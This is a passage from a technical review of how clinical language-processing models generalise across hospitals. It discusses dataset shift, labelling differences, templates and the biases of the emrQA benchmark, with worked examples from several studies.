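Most of the Seattle notes in the second test were chosen because they were difficult. Labelling is expensive, and a random sample would include few notes about homeless patients or drug users. Lybarger and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which a program picks the next notes for annotators to label.

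The program was a simple classifier that guessed, for instance, whether a patient currently smoked. It favoured notes on which its own guesses were most uncertain, as long as they differed from the others in the batch. The score of a batch B was

Q(B) = Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^α × u(i)

where u(i) is the classifier's uncertainty about note i, sᵢ is the note's similarity to the rest of the batch, and α sets how much variety counts. With α = 1, a note with uncertainty 0.9 and similarity 0.8 adds 0.18 to the score. A note with uncertainty 0.5 and similarity 0.2 adds 0.40, so the program would prefer it.

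This is a good way to choose training notes, and the researchers found that it improved extraction most for drug use, homelessness and unemployment. But the competition also used the Seattle training notes to test the systems trained only on Boston notes. The program had selected 79% of those 1,751 Seattle notes. The other 259 notes in this test set were a random sample, so the program had selected about 69% of the whole set. The test notes in the Boston → Boston and Both → Seattle tests were all random.

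The 12.7 points that Microsoft lost therefore reflect both a new hospital and harder notes. The 11.5 points it gained in the third test also mix two effects, because the test notes became easier just as the system received local training. San Antonio lost 14 points and then gained 16. That would be a recovery of 117%, which is a good reason not to use these scores to calculate the share of the loss recovered.

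A fairer comparison uses only the 259 random Seattle notes. On these, the top three teams scored 4 points lower than in Boston on triggers, and 7 points lower on both details with fixed values, such as status, and copied details, such as amount. Philadelphia replaced Florida in the top three in Seattle. Using Seattle's top three for both tests would lower the Boston average by about half a point and make the loss slightly smaller.

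Much of the remaining loss is in housing. For living status, the top teams lost 14 points on triggers and 17 on details with fixed values. Lybarger and colleagues judged that the systems generalised well on alcohol, drugs, tobacco and employment. On random Seattle notes, teams with local training did about as well as teams had done on Boston notes, so training on local notes recovered most of the loss. But these teams had 2,010 local notes, compared with 120 in the Pakistani study.

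The same students labelled both sets, so labelling probably doesn't explain the remaining 4 to 7 points. The loss comes from the notes, but these differ in more than the hospital. The Boston notes are all discharge summaries of intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012. In Seattle, the researchers drew their sample from 118,000 notes, of which only about 5,000 were discharge summaries and 83,000 came from emergency departments. A system trained on Boston discharge summaries might lose a few points even on emergency notes from Boston. The two sets also use different placeholder text to hide patients' names and dates. Comparing discharge summaries from the same years at both hospitals would have isolated the effect of the hospital much better.

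### What the systems got wrong in Seattle

The organisers read the notes on which the top teams had done worst. Seattle clinicians often used templates, and some left them blank, as in "Tobacco use: _ Alcohol: _ Drug Use: _". Systems trained on Boston notes reported substance use when they read these blank templates. They also missed real cases because some Seattle notes used different words, such as "toxic habits", or "nicotine" where a Boston doctor would have written "tobacco".

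Homelessness was harder to identify. Boston notes usually had the word "homeless", but Seattle notes might describe a patient as "undomiciled" or "living on street", or give only the name of a shelter, such as Union Gospel Mission. Seattle emergency department staff know what that name means, but a model trained on Boston notes can't learn it from them. Systems also missed patients in nursing facilities and adult family homes, which the Boston notes rarely mentioned.

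A system can mislabel notes from another hospital even when both hospitals use the same guidelines, because the examples it learned from may not show how every rule applies. In one case, the guidelines told annotators to record a living situation only if the note made clear whether the patient lived alone, with family or with others, or was homeless. "Lives in a private residence" doesn't make that clear, so the student annotators left it unlabelled. The Boston notes contained no such sentences, and systems that learned from Boston examples wrongly marked them as living situations.

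A general-purpose model can in principle avoid this, because its user can include the rules in its instructions. Dogan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the full guidelines and 50 labelled examples, ran each note three times and took a majority vote. The model reached an F1 of 0.866, which would have put it third in the Both → Seattle test. It also did better with the full guidelines than with a language model's summary of them. But the 50 examples came from both hospitals, so this did not test the model at an unseen hospital. The scoring was also easier, because a copied detail only had to overlap with the reference to count. The same method gave 0.825 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.591 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that sometimes took facts from the examples instead of the patient's note.

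Systems in the competition did worse on patients in riskier circumstances. They extracted "denies tobacco" more reliably than current or past smoking, alcohol and tobacco use more reliably than drug use, and living with family more reliably than homelessness. Notes with several events of the same type, such as the use of three drugs at different times, were harder than notes with one. Local training did not remove the difficulty. One of the hard cases in the third test was a patient whose homelessness a reader had to infer from "Compass housing", the name of another shelter.

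A hospital that uses such a system to find patients who need help with housing will therefore undercount them by more than the overall F1 suggests. The system will also score lower at a hospital with more homeless patients, even if the staff there write exactly as they do in Boston, and the lower score will look like a failure to transfer.

### Houston notes and the i2b2 collection

*Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) looked at ordinary medical concepts instead of social history. Its 1,588 notes came from four sources: 1,342 from UT Physicians, a medical practice in Houston; 146 sample reports from MTSamples, a public website; and 50 each from MIMIC-III and i2b2 2010. Five annotators labelled all the notes for problems, tests, drugs and other treatments under new guidelines, and their labels replaced the original i2b2 ones.

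The researchers fine-tuned BERT and several LLaMA models on 1,413 notes from the first three sources and kept all 50 i2b2 notes for testing. The F1 scores below count only exact boundary matches.

| Source of test notes | Training notes from that source | BERT | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.833 | 0.869 | 0.876 |
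| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.855 |
| i2b2 2010 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.872 |

BERT scored 12 points lower on i2b2 than on the Houston notes, and LLaMA-3-70B (the version with 70 billion parameters) scored 6 points lower. The training data included only 25 examples from MIMIC-III and none from i2b2. BERT scored just 1 point higher on MIMIC-III than on i2b2, and LLaMA-3-70B scored nearly 2 points lower. Much of the gap between Houston and i2b2 must therefore reflect how difficult the notes are, or how few of the training notes resembled them. The move to a new hospital probably accounts for less than BERT's full 12-point drop, and the results are weak evidence that a larger model halves the loss.

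Hu and colleagues chose the i2b2 notes to test generalisation to new institutions, but some of the notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which is not new because it also produced MIMIC-III. The BERT model they used for concepts was also pretrained on MIMIC-III.

About half the gap comes from disagreement over where a concept starts and ends in the text. When the researchers also accepted concepts that overlapped with the reference, BERT's fall from Houston to i2b2 shrank from 12 points to 6, and LLaMA-3-70B's from 6 to 3. The smaller figures are the relevant ones for a hospital that only wants to know which patients have pneumonia.

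The Houston notes seem to be unusually easy for a model that has trained on them. In the Houston training notes, annotators marked 85,457 problems and 46,218 negations of problems, or 54 negations per 100 problems, compared with 20 per 100 in the MIMIC-III training notes and 19 in the i2b2 test notes. The high rate probably comes from checklists of absent symptoms ("no fever, no cough, no chest pain"), which a model can learn quickly from 1,292 notes that contain many of them.

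The supplement contains the most useful result for the question of rich and poor countries. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on the 25 MIMIC-III notes alone, and it scored 0.818 on other MIMIC-III notes, 0.804 on MTSamples, 0.783 on i2b2 and 0.661 on the Houston notes. The 16-point fall on the Houston notes is about as large as the smallest falls in the Pakistani study, even though both sets of notes are American and the same team labelled them. The Houston notes were the hardest for this model but the easiest for a model trained on Houston notes.

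A model that has learned from 25 notes may transfer worse than one that has learned from a few hundred, so a well-trained model might lose fewer than 16 points. The LLaMA model in the same experiment lost only 6 points in Houston, although the supplement is inconsistent about which version of LLaMA it was. Still, a drop of 15 points is possible within the United States, which weakens the case for a global divide.

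The supplement also shows that notes from elsewhere can help very little. BERT reached 0.783 on i2b2 with 25 MIMIC-III notes, and adding 1,388 notes from Houston and MTSamples raised this by 1.5 points, to 0.798.

Hu and colleagues also tested relation extraction, which links a concept to its details, such as a drug to its dose. On this task, the larger model was no longer more robust to a new source. BERT fell from 0.898 in Houston to 0.703 on i2b2, and LLaMA-3-70B fell from 0.937 to 0.744, a loss of a little over 19 points for each. LLaMA-3-70B scored about 4 points higher than BERT on both sources.

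The experiment has no equivalent of the third test in Seattle. No model was trained on i2b2 notes with the new labels, so we can't know how well a locally trained model would have scored on them. The labels are also less certain than those for social history. While the annotators were still in training, their agreement with the lead annotator, measured as F1, was between 75% and 83%. When the researchers later checked 40 sentences from each source, they found an annotation error rate of 7.5%, and the models had marked concepts that the annotators missed. If some annotators labelled mostly Houston notes and others mostly Boston notes, part of the difference between sources could come from differences in how the annotators labelled.

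### What the larger models cost to run

LLaMA-3-70B was the best model on the i2b2 notes, but it needs a lot of computing resources, which Hu and colleagues measured on Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| | BERT | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, processor-hours | 97 | 39 | 274 |
| Energy for training, kWh | 16 | 13 | 101 |
| Memory in use, GB | 66 | 73 | 146 |
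| Time per i2b2 note, seconds | 1.6 | 6.7 | 35.7 |

BERT took longer to train than the much larger LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran BERT through the training notes 20 times and the LLaMA models only twice. They also used a compressed form of LLaMA and adjusted only a small set of added weights, which reduced the memory needed for training.

The computing needed to run a model matters more than the computing needed to train it, because a hospital trains a model once and then runs it on every note. At the speeds in the table, a million notes like those in i2b2 would take BERT about 19 days, LLaMA-3-8B about 78 days and LLaMA-3-70B more than a year. The largest model also needs two of the processors. A hospital could shorten these times with more processors or better software, but the difference between the models is too large to ignore.

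Hu and colleagues recommend LLaMA for hospitals with few labelled notes and BERT for those with plenty, where the larger models add only about a point. For concept extraction, LLaMA-3-8B looks like the sensible compromise. On i2b2, it beat BERT by 5 points, compared with 7 for LLaMA-3-70B, and took about a fifth of the 70B model's running time.

### Social factors at four institutions

Keloth, Selek and Chen (2025), in *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions*, extended the work on social history to 21 factors and four institutions. The institutions were a psychiatric hospital and a physician practice in Texas, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the Mayo Clinic, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models for Social Determinants of Health Information Extraction* (Keloth, Selek and colleagues, 2024). The models classified which factors were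 present, which is easier than marking the exact words. At the simpler of two levels, they identified only the factor, such as housing, and at the harder level, they also gave its value.

When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, a fine-tuned LLaMA model did best, with an F1 above 0.9 at the simpler level and above 0.84 at the harder one. Across datasets, Keloth and colleagues found "remaining obstacles", even though all four datasets used the same 21 factors. They report that the institutions differed substantially in how they documented social factors and in how often each factor appeared, and that these differences depended on the patients and the type of note as well as the hospital. A psychiatric hospital and a general practice in the same state could easily differ more than two general practices in different states.

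The team planned to release models trained on all four datasets combined. This gives a fifth hospital a broader starting point, but none of the four datasets can then serve as an external test.

### Keyword rules that moved from Indiana to Florida

The strongest report of successful transfer concerns a tool that does not use a language model. Researchers in Indiana wrote rules that search notes for words and phrases about money and housing problems, such as the lack of a permanent address. The Regenstrief Institute's news item *Natural language processing to extract social risk factors influencing health* (2023) describes "excellent performance" on more than six million notes from a health system in Florida.

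The researchers adjusted the rules for the Florida notes, so this was not an external validation in the usual sense. They had to allow for local templates, shelter names and regional wording, and similar differences had caused problems for Boston-trained systems in Seattle. The Regenstrief Institute called the changes "relatively simple". Rules are easier to adapt in this way than a BERT model, because a programmer can add a shelter's name to a list in a minute, whereas the model needs labelled notes that contain the name.

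The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. The tool flagged about 13,000 notes for financial insecurity and 19,000 for housing instability. The researchers checked 10% of the flagged notes and an equal number of unflagged ones, and every measure, including precision and recall, was above 0.87. But half of the notes they checked had a flag, compared with far fewer than 1% of the full set.

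Suppose 90% of the 13,000 flags for financial insecurity were right, and the tool missed a problem in 1% of the unflagged notes. A sample of 1,300 flagged and 1,300 unflagged notes would contain 1,170 correct flags and 13 misses, a recall of 99%. The full six million notes would contain 11,700 correct flags and about 60,000 misses, a recall of 16%. Unless the researchers corrected for the sampling, their result is evidence that the tool's flags were usually right in Florida, but not that it found most of the patients in difficulty.

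Keyword rules are especially prone to missing cases because people describe hardship in many ways. *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model*, a study of a similar housing tool in three American health systems, gives the example of a patient who "sleeps on her friend's couch". Although all three systems used Epic's record software, the researchers had to modify the rules to suit each one's data and working routines.

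## What differs between one hospital's notes and another's

The notes of two hospitals can differ in their wording, in how many medical concepts they contain, and in what the annotators accept as a correct label. Any of these differences can lower a model's F1 score at a new hospital, but they need different remedies. A model can learn unfamiliar wording from local notes. F1 also falls when concepts are rarer, even if the model works as well as before, and when annotators follow a different labelling rule, even if the model's answers are correct under the old one.

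### Three kinds of dataset shift

Let x be a piece of text, such as a word in its sentence, and y its label. P(x) is the probability of that text in a hospital's notes, P(y) is the share of words with that label, and P(y ∣ x) is the probability that an annotator gives text x the label y. The joint probability of text and label splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y ∣ x) = P(y) × P(x ∣ y)

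*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the standard kinds of shift by which factor changes while its partner stays fixed.

| Name | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the text | P(y ∣ x) | Doctors write "homeless" at one hospital and "undomiciled" at another |
| Label shift | P(y), the frequency of the labels | P(x ∣ y) | One hospital has fewer homeless patients, whom its staff describe in the same words |
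| Concept shift | P(y ∣ x), the rule that links text to label | P(x) | One team of annotators includes "mild" in "mild pulmonary oedema" and another leaves it out |

Real hospitals differ in all of these ways at once, and label shift never occurs alone. A hospital with fewer homeless patients has fewer notes with the word "homeless", so P(x) changes too. P(y ∣ x) also changes if the text is ambiguous. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). Neurologists and cardiologists may use the abbreviation in the same way, but it usually means multiple sclerosis in a neurology clinic and mitral stenosis in a cardiology clinic because the patients differ.

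### A limit on the error at a new hospital

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error when it moves to a new source of data. For a model h that gives yes-or-no labels, a source hospital S and a target hospital T, the limit is

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + d₁(S, T) + min(Eₛ|fₛ(x) − fₜ(x)|, Eₜ|fₛ(x) − fₜ(x)|)

- εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) are the shares of words that the model mislabels at the source and at the target.
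- d₁(S, T) measures how much the text differs. It is twice the largest gap between the two hospitals in the probability of any set of texts.
- fₛ and fₜ are the two labelling rules. The last term is their average disagreement, over the text of whichever hospital gives the smaller figure.

Covariate shift enlarges d₁, and concept shift enlarges the last term. Label shift enlarges d₁ and also enlarges the last term when the text is ambiguous, as "MS" is.

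Suppose a model mislabels 5% of words at the hospital where it was trained. At a new hospital, 10% of words are local shorthand that never occurs at the training hospital, and the other 90% follow the same pattern as there. The two hospitals' labelling rules disagree on 2% of words at either hospital. Then d₁ is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, and the theorem's upper limit on the error at the new hospital is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02, or 27%. Even if the model got all the shorthand wrong, its true error could not exceed 17%. The theorem is therefore more useful for separating the causes of error than for predicting a model's score.

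Nobody can estimate d₁ reliably from a sample of notes, so Ben-David and colleagues also proved a more practical version. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here d measures only the differences in text that could affect the type of model in use. Researchers can estimate d by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' notes apart. The more accurate the classifier is, the larger d is. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error at the two hospitals that any single model of that type could achieve. If the two hospitals' annotators label the same sentences differently, no model can match both sets of labels, and λ is large.

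A hospital can therefore compare its wording with that of the training notes before labelling any of its own, because estimating d requires no labels, whereas λ requires labels for both sets of notes. Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling rules to differ little in practice. This assumption is reasonable for spam, one of their examples, because most people agree on what spam is, but it is riskier for clinical notes, where annotators on the same team often disagree about the boundaries of a concept.

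### Rarer concepts

The theorem limits the share of words a model gets wrong, and that share can move in the opposite direction from F1. For example, a model might find 90% of concept tokens and wrongly mark 2% of the others when tested on 1,000 tokens from each of two hospitals.

| | 20% of tokens are concepts | 5% of tokens are concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept tokens | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, marked | 180 | 45 |
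| Other tokens | 800 | 950 |
| Of these, wrongly marked | 16 | 19 |
| Precision | 180/196 = 0.92 | 45/64 = 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| All errors | 36 | 24 |

F1 is 12 points lower at the second hospital, although the model behaves identically at both and makes a third fewer errors at the second. The score falls because the second hospital's notes contain fewer true concepts relative to the number of false alarms.

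If two hospitals' notes differed only in how often concepts appear (label shift), a model's recall would be the same on both. In the Pakistani study, American-trained BioMegatron lost 10 points of recall and 20 points of precision on the local notes, so rarer concepts can't be the whole explanation. The locally tuned version also lost 20 points of precision on American notes, but label shift alone would have raised its precision if those notes had more concepts per line.

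Label frequencies vary widely. *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential* found significant differences in the density of clinical concepts between radiology, pathology and progress notes, so a different mix of notes is enough to cause label shift. Researchers can also cause label shift through their choice of notes to annotate. In Seattle, Lybarger and colleagues chose notes with a program that, by design, increased the share with risk factors such as unstable housing.

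A difference in how often each label occurs is the easiest kind of shift to correct. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the corrections work on a handful of label frequencies instead of on the text itself, which has far more dimensions. For instance, a hospital that knows the concepts are rarer in its notes than in the training data can require a higher probability before the model marks a word.

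A popular alternative is to train a model to give the notes of both hospitals the same distribution of internal values, in the hope that it will work equally well on both. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that this raises the error at the new hospital if the label frequencies differ enough. In the example above, a model with matched distributions marks the same share of tokens at both hospitals. The true shares are 20% and 5%, so its two error rates must add up to at least 15%, while the original model's add up to only 6%.

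### Different labelling rules

In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) tested whether programs could tell an affirmed concept ("wheezing") from a negated one ("no wheezing"). Many researchers considered this problem solved because simple keyword rules had done well in published tests. The programs received the correct position of every concept and only had to decide whether the note negated it.

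The team used four collections. SHARP contains radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Group Health, a health system in Seattle. MiPACQ mixes Mayo notes with encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions. The other two are i2b2 2010 and a small set of sentences from Pittsburgh. The table gives F1 scores on the three larger collections.

| Training data | SHARP | i2b2 2010 | MiPACQ |
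|---|---|---|---|
| The same collection | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.736 |
| The best single other collection | 0.747 | 0.826 | 0.719 |
| All three other collections | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.691 |
| All four collections | 0.897 | 0.926 | 0.753 |
| None (keyword rules) | 0.623 | 0.821 | 0.713 |

The keyword rules scored 0.953 on the Pittsburgh sentences, which came from the medical centre where researchers first developed the rules, but 0.623 on SHARP. Training on more outside data also made little difference, since a program trained on a fifth of the i2b2 notes did about as well on SHARP and MiPACQ as one trained on all of them.

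Part of the loss on SHARP is probably due to label shift. The annotators marked 4.2% of the concepts in the SHARP test notes as negated, compared with 19.5% in the i2b2 test notes. The program trained on i2b2 had an F1 of 0.936 on i2b2 and 0.747 on SHARP. If its precision and recall on i2b2 were equal, and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same on SHARP, its F1 there would have been about 0.82. The lower share of negated concepts alone could then account for about 12 of the 19 points it lost. This estimate is rough because the SHARP test notes contain only 48 negated concepts.

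Labelling rules also differed. The i2b2 annotators marked "afebrile" (without fever) as a negated problem. Under the other guidelines, it did not count as negated because it has no separate negating word such as "no". Words and abbreviations with a built-in negation made up 8.3% of the negated concepts in one part of i2b2. A program that has learned another collection's rule could miss all of them.

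Rules about where a phrase starts and ends matter more for concept extraction. The i2b2 guidelines include "her" in "her shortness of breath", while SHARP's annotators mostly marked the longest phrase that matched a term in a standard medical vocabulary. Under exact-match scoring, a model that has learned one rule gets no credit for such phrases under the other.

Wu and colleagues found no single cause for the losses. Neither the length of the concepts nor their type, which the guidelines affected most, fully explained them. The type of note contributed somewhat. "Denies" is a strong sign of negation in most clinical notes ("patient denies chest pain"), but it was nearly useless in SHARP because radiologists rarely report what a patient told them.

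When hospitals label their notes by different rules, unlabelled text cannot correct for the difference. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this annotation shift and gives the example of health centres that use different grading scales, or have trainees do the labelling at one centre and senior radiologists at another. It suggests calibrating the labels or redoing some of them, which is tedious. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) likewise considers concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any model, and expects the solution to require further learning, possibly from new labelled examples, as in local fine-tuning.

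### Abbreviations, templates and copied text

*Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) compares two public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, one in Melbourne and one in a rural region. A model trained to detect self-harm in the Melbourne hospital's emergency notes had an area under the precision-recall curve (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.85 there and 0.78 at the regional hospital. Self-harm was slightly more common in the regional notes (1.7% against 1.4%), which should, if anything, have raised the score, so the difference in frequency doesn't explain the drop.

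To compare the wording of the two hospitals' notes, Chen and colleagues gave each word and phrase a weight that rises with its frequency in a note and falls if it is common across all the notes. The cosine similarity between the hospitals' average weights, where 1 means the same profile and 0 means no terms in common, was 0.822 for single words, 0.628 for two-word phrases and 0.473 for three-word phrases. The two hospitals used much the same words but combined them differently. However, similarity falls with phrase length between any two sets of notes, and the paper gives no baseline, such as the similarity between two halves of the Melbourne notes.

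Fewer than half of the 472 single words that helped identify self-harm in Melbourne also did so at the regional hospital. The shared words were mostly obvious, such as "overdose", "tablets" and "suicidal". Useful terms found only at the regional hospital included "biba" (brought in by ambulance) and "section 351", the legal power under which police bring in a person who seems mentally ill. The phrase "recent relationship breakdown" helped only in Melbourne, perhaps because that hospital had an emergency mental health team that asked about such things.

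The model in that study counts words and phrases and is not a language model. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a language model would perform better. A language model may link "overdose" with "took too many tablets", but it can't infer the meaning of a local abbreviation so easily. A BERT model might split "biba" (brought in by ambulance) into "bi" and "ba", neither of which relates to ambulances. The surrounding words can help, but in a hurried triage note these are often abbreviations too.

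Abbreviations can reduce accuracy even within one country. *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* tested a model that detects abbreviations and found that its F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.85 when it moved from cardiology to general medicine. The team attributes the fall to abbreviations and contexts that were new to the model.

Templates make the differences more systematic. *Assessment of the impact of EHR heterogeneity for clinical research* reports that radiologists at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, which used report templates, often wrote "no acute territorial infarction" to rule out a recent stroke. The phrase never appeared in reports from the Mayo Clinic, which did not use templates. A model that misreads an unfamiliar template will repeat the error in every report that contains it, as happened with the blank templates in Seattle.

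*Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* found a similar split in how staff recorded whether patients could manage daily activities. Two institutions relied heavily on standard assessment forms, though they used them quite differently, and the third did not use them at all. Document names also vary, according to *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, so a program may select the wrong notes to process.

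Carrell, Schoen and colleagues (2017) adapted a program that measures colonoscopy quality for use in four settings that differed in location, type of practice and record system. The program eventually worked, but adapting it took considerably more time and effort than they had expected, partly because of varied report structures and idiosyncratic language.

Copied text can raise a model's internal score. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that notes at Oregon Health & Science University, a medical centre in Portland, became 60% longer between 2009 and 2018, and that in 38 of 46 specialties more than half of the typical note repeated earlier text. If researchers divide a patient's notes between training and testing, the model will be tested on sentences it has already seen. Part of the drop in its score at the next hospital is then only the loss of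 that advantage. The Pakistani study avoided the problem in its local notes by taking one note per patient.

A hospital can measure how much of the text in its notes is copied. Epic's record software logs the origin of every character in a note, and *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* describes how researchers group the log's 12 categories of origin into copied, templated and directly entered text.

### Ten doctors, ten cases

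Most comparisons between hospitals mix writing style with medical content, because different doctors are writing about different patients. Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems* by asking ten Japanese doctors from different institutions to write up the same ten cases as they would at work. The cases were in the style of medical board exams and included appendicitis, lung cancer and a heart attack. Two annotators marked the disease names in the resulting 100 progress notes under the guidelines already used for 148 published case reports, so the labelling rules were the same for both sets.

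The team fine-tuned a Japanese BERT and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 that had already received extra training in Japanese. BERT labelled each token, while LLaMA copied out the sentence and put tags around the disease names. The scores are F1 for exact matches, averaged over three runs.

| Training notes → test notes | BERT | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports → case reports | 0.737 | 0.784 |
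| Case reports → progress notes | 0.598 | 0.698 |
| Progress notes → progress notes | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| Progress notes → case reports | 0.555 | 0.672 |

BERT lost 13.9 points when it moved from case reports to progress notes, and LLaMA lost 8.6. The losses in the other direction were 24.2 and 14.7 points, but these are probably inflated. The progress notes cover only ten cases, and the article doesn't mention keeping any case out of the training set, so a model tested on one doctor's account of appendicitis had probably trained on several others.

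To compare style with content, the researchers averaged the scores of the models trained on case reports by doctor and by case. Ten doctors each wrote notes on the same ten cases, so differences between doctors' averages reflect style, and differences between cases' averages reflect content. Both models' scores varied more between cases than between doctors. LLaMA's scores were fairly steady across doctors, while BERT did very badly on some doctors' notes. Even LLaMA's scores dropped sharply on certain cases.

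This is good evidence that content matters more than a doctor's personal style, but it doesn't cover all of style. A habit that all ten doctors shared in their progress notes but that is absent from case reports, such as writing in fragments, lowers the overall score without creating a difference between doctors. The doctors also wrote these notes for the study, with no queue of patients and no earlier note to copy from, so real hospital notes may vary more in style. But the researchers had asked for realistic notes of varying readability, which may have led some doctors to exaggerate.

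On the progress notes, BERT and LLaMA found about the same share of the disease names (recall was 0.71 and 0.69), but BERT's precision was only 0.52, compared with 0.71 for LLaMA. BERT marked "tumor markers" and "platelets" as diseases. In a sentence that reported a haemoglobin level of "Hb8.1g/dl" and a nutritional disorder, it marked the fragment "Hb8" and missed the disorder. Japanese has no spaces between words, and a laboratory value run together with its unit splits into pieces that mean little by themselves.

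Shimizu and colleagues think LLaMA avoided such errors because it generates the whole sentence with its tags instead of classifying one token at a time. That is plausible, but LLaMA also has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT and was trained on far more text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. They didn't test a BERT model pretrained on Japanese medical text, which might not have labelled platelets as a disease.

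Because the content of notes has a large effect, a model trained on intensive care notes from Boston would probably score lower on notes from a cancer network in Pakistan, even if the same doctors had written both sets.

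## Why question answering loses more than concept extraction

In the Pakistani study, American-trained models lost at least 35 points in question answering but only about 15 to 26 in concept extraction. The two losses are measured on different scales, and much of the larger one may come from the form of the answers rather than their content. Still, experiments on American notes suggest that question answering also loses accuracy when people phrase their questions differently, a weakness that concept extraction doesn't share.

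### How emrQA was made

The American-trained models learned to answer questions from emrQA. Pampari and colleagues built this collection in four steps:

1. They gathered doctors' questions. A poll at the Veterans Administration, the American health service for former soldiers, supplied 976, an earlier project with medical students supplied 5,696, and an observational study supplied 15.
2. They replaced the medical terms with placeholders, so that "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of |medication|?" After experts had corrected the results, 680 templates remained.
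3. A doctor wrote a logical form for each template, which is a formal statement of what the question asks for. The 680 templates needed only 94 logical forms because so many were paraphrases of one another.
4. A program filled the templates with terms that annotators had already labelled in the i2b2 notes. If they had linked nitroglycerin to 40 mg, the program could produce "What is the dosage of nitroglycerin?" The answer was the whole line of the note that contained the dose.

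This method produced hundreds of thousands of answers without a doctor having to write any, but it also produced a lot of repetition. On average, seven templates are paraphrases of the same question, such as "How was the |problem| managed?" and "What treatments for |problem| has this patient tried?" The medication part of emrQA has 255,908 question-answer pairs on only 261 notes, or nearly a thousand per note.

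Most of this repetition adds nothing to training. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* reports that a model trained on 20% of the medication questions did about as well as one trained on all of them. For the relation questions, which concern links between problems, tests and treatments, 5% was enough.

The old labels also limited the collection's coverage, so only 53% of the question types have answers. For example, "How much does the patient smoke?" has no answer because the i2b2 annotators had not labelled the amount.

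### Answers that a model can find by matching words

*Clinical Reading Comprehension* examined 50 question-answer pairs from each of the two main parts of emrQA, medication and relation. The answer contained the question's key phrase in 96% of the medication pairs and all of the relation pairs. A model can therefore do well by finding the drug or disease named in the question and returning the line around it.

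Pampari and colleagues estimated that 39% of the questions require medical or general knowledge. But when the later team read 100 of a leading model's errors, a lack of such knowledge could explain only 2% of them. About 90% came from the dataset itself. For example, the model's answer started or ended at a slightly different point from the reference answer, or was correct but missing from the reference.

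The team also asked medical experts to mark their own answers to the sampled questions. These matched emrQA's answers exactly for 92% of the relation questions but only 26% of the medication questions, because many of the medication notes split sentences across lines. In one case, the right answer was "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl" (both are antibiotics), but emrQA's answer left out everything before "Flagyl" and included an unrelated remark that the patient had no fever.

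The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the word overlap between an answer and emrQA's reference answer. DocReader is a simpler model than BERT.

| Source of answers | Medication questions | Relation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts (sample of 50 each) | 0.747 | 0.954 |
| DocReader | 0.705 | 0.949 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.691 | 0.931 |

The models nearly match the experts, but only at reproducing emrQA's lines. In the Pakistani study, the models had ROUGE-L scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on emrQA, which suggests that the study used the relation questions. On medication questions, the same models would probably have scored near 0.70, and the drop in Pakistan might have looked about 25 points smaller.

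### The right answer in the wrong form

Suppose a note contains the line "Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily, repeat HbA1c in three months", and a doctor asks what dose of metformin the patient takes. A model trained on emrQA returns the whole line. If the reference answer is the whole line, the model's answer scores 1 on both BLEU and ROUGE-L. If a clinician wrote "500 mg twice daily" as the reference, only four of the model's eleven words match, and the same answer scores 0.53 on ROUGE-L and 0.23 on BLEU.

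The main text of the Pakistani article doesn't describe the form of the clinicians' reference answers, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from this. The scores are consistent with a difference in length, though. ROUGE-L stays the same if the answer and the reference are swapped, so a difference in length lowers the score equally in both directions. Each model's ROUGE-L on the other country's notes differed by less than 7 points between the two directions, while the gap in three-label concept extraction was between 6 and 16 points. This is only suggestive, since the models might have transferred equally badly in both directions for other reasons.

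A difference in the form of the answers would also help explain why fine-tuning on 120 local notes recovered so much of the loss, because a model doesn't need many examples to learn to return a phrase instead of a line.

This problem affects concept extraction less, because annotators may disagree over the boundaries of a phrase but wouldn't mark the whole line. A concept-extraction model that misses one drug can still label the other thirty concepts in the note correctly, while a question-answering model that picks the wrong line may get no credit for that question. However, the Pakistani notes are much shorter than the American ones, which should make the right line easier to find.

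### New questions about other notes

*Clinical Reading Comprehension* includes a small test in which both the notes and the questions differ from the training data. Medical experts wrote 50 questions about notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database, and the team used F1 to score the answers of models trained on emrQA's relation questions.

| Questions | Number | DocReader | ClinicalBERT |
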